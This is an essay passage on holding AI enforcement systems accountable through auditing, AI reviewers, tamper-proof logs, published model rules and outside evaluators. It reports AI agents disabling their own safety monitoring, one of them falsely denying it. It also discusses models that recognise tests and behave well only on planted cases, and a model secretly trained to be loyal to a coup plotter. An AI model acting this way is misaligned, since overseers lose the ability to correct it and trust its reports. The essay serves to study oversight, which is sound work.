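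An AI enforcer has no reputation to lose. Bentham's moral sanction, the disapproval of the public, hurts an official because he depends on his neighbours' goodwill, but software does not. Automation also removes many of the clerks who might have leaked evidence of abuse. Exposure can still hurt the reputations of the minister who ordered the system and the company that sold it, but each can blame the other or call the abuse a technical error.

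### Replaying a decision

Optimists answer that a machine is easier to examine than a person. Auditors with a copy of an AI system can rerun a decision with one fact changed, whereas nobody can make a police officer forget a driver's face and decide again. Suppose the system froze the account of a woman who had donated to an opposition party. Auditors run her case 1,000 times with the donation and 1,000 times without it. If the system freezes the account 900 times with the donation and 40 times without, the donation affected the result, whatever reason the system printed. The auditors need the version that made the decision and the data it used, so the government would have to require suppliers to keep both.

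AI enforcers are also easier to correct. Shaming a corrupt inspector may reform only that inspector, but repairing a shared model changes all ten million decisions it makes the next day. Publicity can therefore work without any deterrent effect on the software, as long as it reaches someone able and willing to fix it.

The optimists' best answer to the problem of volume is to have other AI systems read everything. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 90% of grave abuses and one in 10,000 proper decisions. Each day it would flag nine abuses and about 1,000 proper decisions, and people would read only the flagged decisions.

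| Method | People on duty each day | Abuses they would expect to see in a year, out of 3,650 |
|---|---|---|
| People read every record | 104,000 | 3,650 |
| People check three million random records | 86 | 3 |
| An AI reviewer reads every record, and people read what it flags | 11 | 3,285 |

The table assumes that people recognise every abuse they read, which is less likely when only about one flagged record in 112 contains a real abuse. Even so, the reviewer has a very large advantage over random checks if it catches 90% of abuses. Auditors could measure its catch rate by secretly planting 200 invented abuses among the real records and counting how many it flags, but this would test it only on the kinds of abuse they had thought to invent.

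### Reviewers with the same faults or the same owner

An AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the enforcer. Suppose both learned from old police files that treat people from one district as suspicious. When the enforcer wrongly detains someone from that district, the reviewer misses the error. If half of the ten daily abuses are of this kind, the reviewer catches none of those five and 4.5 of the other five. A second reviewer trained on the same files would add little. A reviewer from a rival company would help more if it had learned from different material.

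A separate problem is that a police force that owns both systems also decides what happens to the flags, and its chief may not want a scandal. Developers face a milder version of this problem when they assess their own products. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company assesses the dangers of its models, and Claude, its own AI model, reviews part of the assessment. Such a review costs little and may catch errors, but readers have good reason to want another reviewer that Anthropic did not train. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An enforcer that could tell planted cases from real ones might behave well only on the planted ones.

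Replays and reviews both depend on accurate records. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had weakened its safety monitoring during routine work and that one had falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An AI enforcer should therefore be unable to change the log that auditors use.

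False records from much simpler software have already done serious harm. Between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches, often when none was. The Post Office insisted for years that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely, although staff at the supplier, Fujitsu, could. The victims knew that the figures were wrong, but courts presumed that the computer worked properly. Cryptographic proofs can show that an entry hasn't been changed since it was made, but they can't show that it was true. To check that, auditors need facts from outside the system. For example, they could count the people in the cells and compare the total with the log of arrests.

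### Publishing the rules

A third view is that the public should watch the rules and the people who set them, rather than try to follow individual decisions. One instruction can shape millions of decisions, and a newspaper can print it. Kant's test is also easier to apply to a written instruction than to a principle in an official's head. A police officer may not admit, even to himself, why he stops certain drivers, but the operators of an AI system have to write down at least some of their instructions.

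Two AI companies already publish something like maxims for their models. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announces a new version of its own public description, built around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Neither document was written as a guide to policing. Anthropic's covers its general-access models, so a specialised model for a border force might follow unpublished rules.

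Some of the published rules bear on enforcement. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage in which Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". If training made Claude refuse reliably, its refusals could replace some of the protection lost when a government no longer needs clerks and soldiers who might refuse. Because the rule is public, outsiders can test whether the model follows it by asking for such help.

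The word "illegitimately" is hard to apply. Suppose a government postpones an election after an earthquake, a court approves, and a minister asks for a list of everyone organising a banned protest against the delay. People who agree on the rule may disagree about whether an AI system should supply the list. Worked examples could settle such cases in advance, but only if they cover hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, and so don't teach the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases.

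Publishing rules also doesn't give the public any power over them. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that Anthropic's talk of a constitution risks obscuring who has the power to shape the model's behaviour and who is accountable for it. A national constitution binds the government partly because the government can't easily rewrite it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is far too early to make Anthropic's document hard to amend, because it will need many corrections. Keeping it easy to amend is reasonable for a second draft, but it also lets the company remove a rule that has become inconvenient.

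Anthropic has already weakened commitments in another of its published policies. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, even if its rivals kept going, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied publicly that the change gave the company necessary flexibility. Publicity let Calvin notice the change and get an explanation, but Anthropic did not restore the promise. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, argues for an outside check in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*.

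### Do the models follow the rules?

Anthropic writes in the preface to its constitution that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and promises to be open about the gaps. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new specification. These admissions are to the companies' credit, but the public needs to know how large the gaps are, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

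*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, was based on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and did neither.

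About two weeks later METR published two assessments based on much wider access, and this time the company did redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material, which makes the missing evidence a shallow secret. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. Readers learn that a well-informed outsider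 disagrees with the company, but they can't fully judge who is right.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise nobody can tell a thorough evaluator from one that favours the company, which is the problem of the captured inspector. Cotra, who works with METR, accepts that outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they would not have to rely on evaluators for every judgement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses these ties. Its criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is some evidence against capture, but Gyges is right that a company can end an arrangement it entered voluntarily. A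 police force could also end an evaluator's access to its AI enforcer unless the law gave the evaluator a right to that access.

### Secret loyalty and strict obedience

Publishing a rule also does no good if someone has secretly trained the model to ignore it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that a leader who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and that AI could replace them. In one of their scenarios, an insider at an AI developer trains a model to be secretly loyal to him, it passes the usual tests, and the army deploys it without knowing. They recommend publishing the rules for powerful models, auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems. Auditing would be easier if auditors could inspect the training process as well as the finished model,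 because tests may miss a loyalty that appears only on the day of a coup.

Another proposal uses the law as the published maxim. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for order them to break it, particularly if the agents exercise government power. It calls agents that would follow such orders "AI henchmen". A law-following system would refuse to jail editors without a charge, and citizens could change its rules by electing a different legislature.

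Much then depends on how good the law is and who interprets it. If a court had secretly ruled that everybody's telephone records were "relevant", a law-following AI system would have collected them all. It would also have enforced South Africa's Natives Land Act to the letter. People usually enforce bad laws incompletely, and this has saved some of the victims. In 1851 federal officers in Boston arrested Shadrach Minkins, who had escaped from slavery, under the Fugitive Slave Act. A crowd freed him, and no jury would convict the rescuers. A machine that obeyed the act perfectly would have sent him back. Defenders of law-following AI can reply that officials who ignore bad laws also ignore good ones, and that an AI system free to disobey the law is dangerous in other ways. They are probably right when voters can remove the government.

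### When nobody can resist

Kant warned that someone with clearly superior power need not hide his maxims. In April 2023 Iran's police announced that they would use cameras to identify women without a headscarf in public, and would warn them by text message. The announcement helped the policy, because a woman who knows about the cameras is more likely to cover her hair. But many women in Tehran still went out unveiled, and the government could not punish them all. A system that recognised every unveiled woman and took a fine from her bank account within the hour would remove this limit. Its operators could truthfully publish the rule, the code and the number of fines.

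Publicity is useful against such an enforcer mainly before anyone switches it on, while engineers can still refuse to build it and legislators can refuse to fund it. They could also divide control of it, for example by requiring a court and the legislature to renew its authority every month and making the system stop if either refused. Publicizing abuses would then be useful after the system was running, because either body could respond by stopping it. But this safeguard fails if one person controls both bodies or can change the software to keep running without their approval.

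Researchers could test the three views on a copy of an ordinary system, such as one that issues parking fines, running on invented cases. One team would plant faults in it, including scattered errors, a bias against one district and a secret instruction to fine the mayor's critics. Other teams would look for the faults without knowing what kinds to expect. One would check random records by hand, another would use AI reviewers from the system's own supplier, a third would use AI reviewers from a rival supplier, and a fourth would read the published rules and question the people who wrote them. The optimists would have a strong case if the rival's reviewers found most of the faults, including the secret instruction, and the pessimists would have one if every team missed that instruction. If questioning the rule-writers exposed the instruction when checking the records did not, that would favour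 watching the people who set the rules.

Outsiders could also test whether published rules are a reliable guide to a model's conduct. They would give the model the same few hundred hard cases before and after each update, and compare changes in its responses with changes in the rules. If a company forbids something new and the model then stops doing it, the rules are informative. If the model's conduct changes while the rules stay the same, people who watch only the rules will miss the change.
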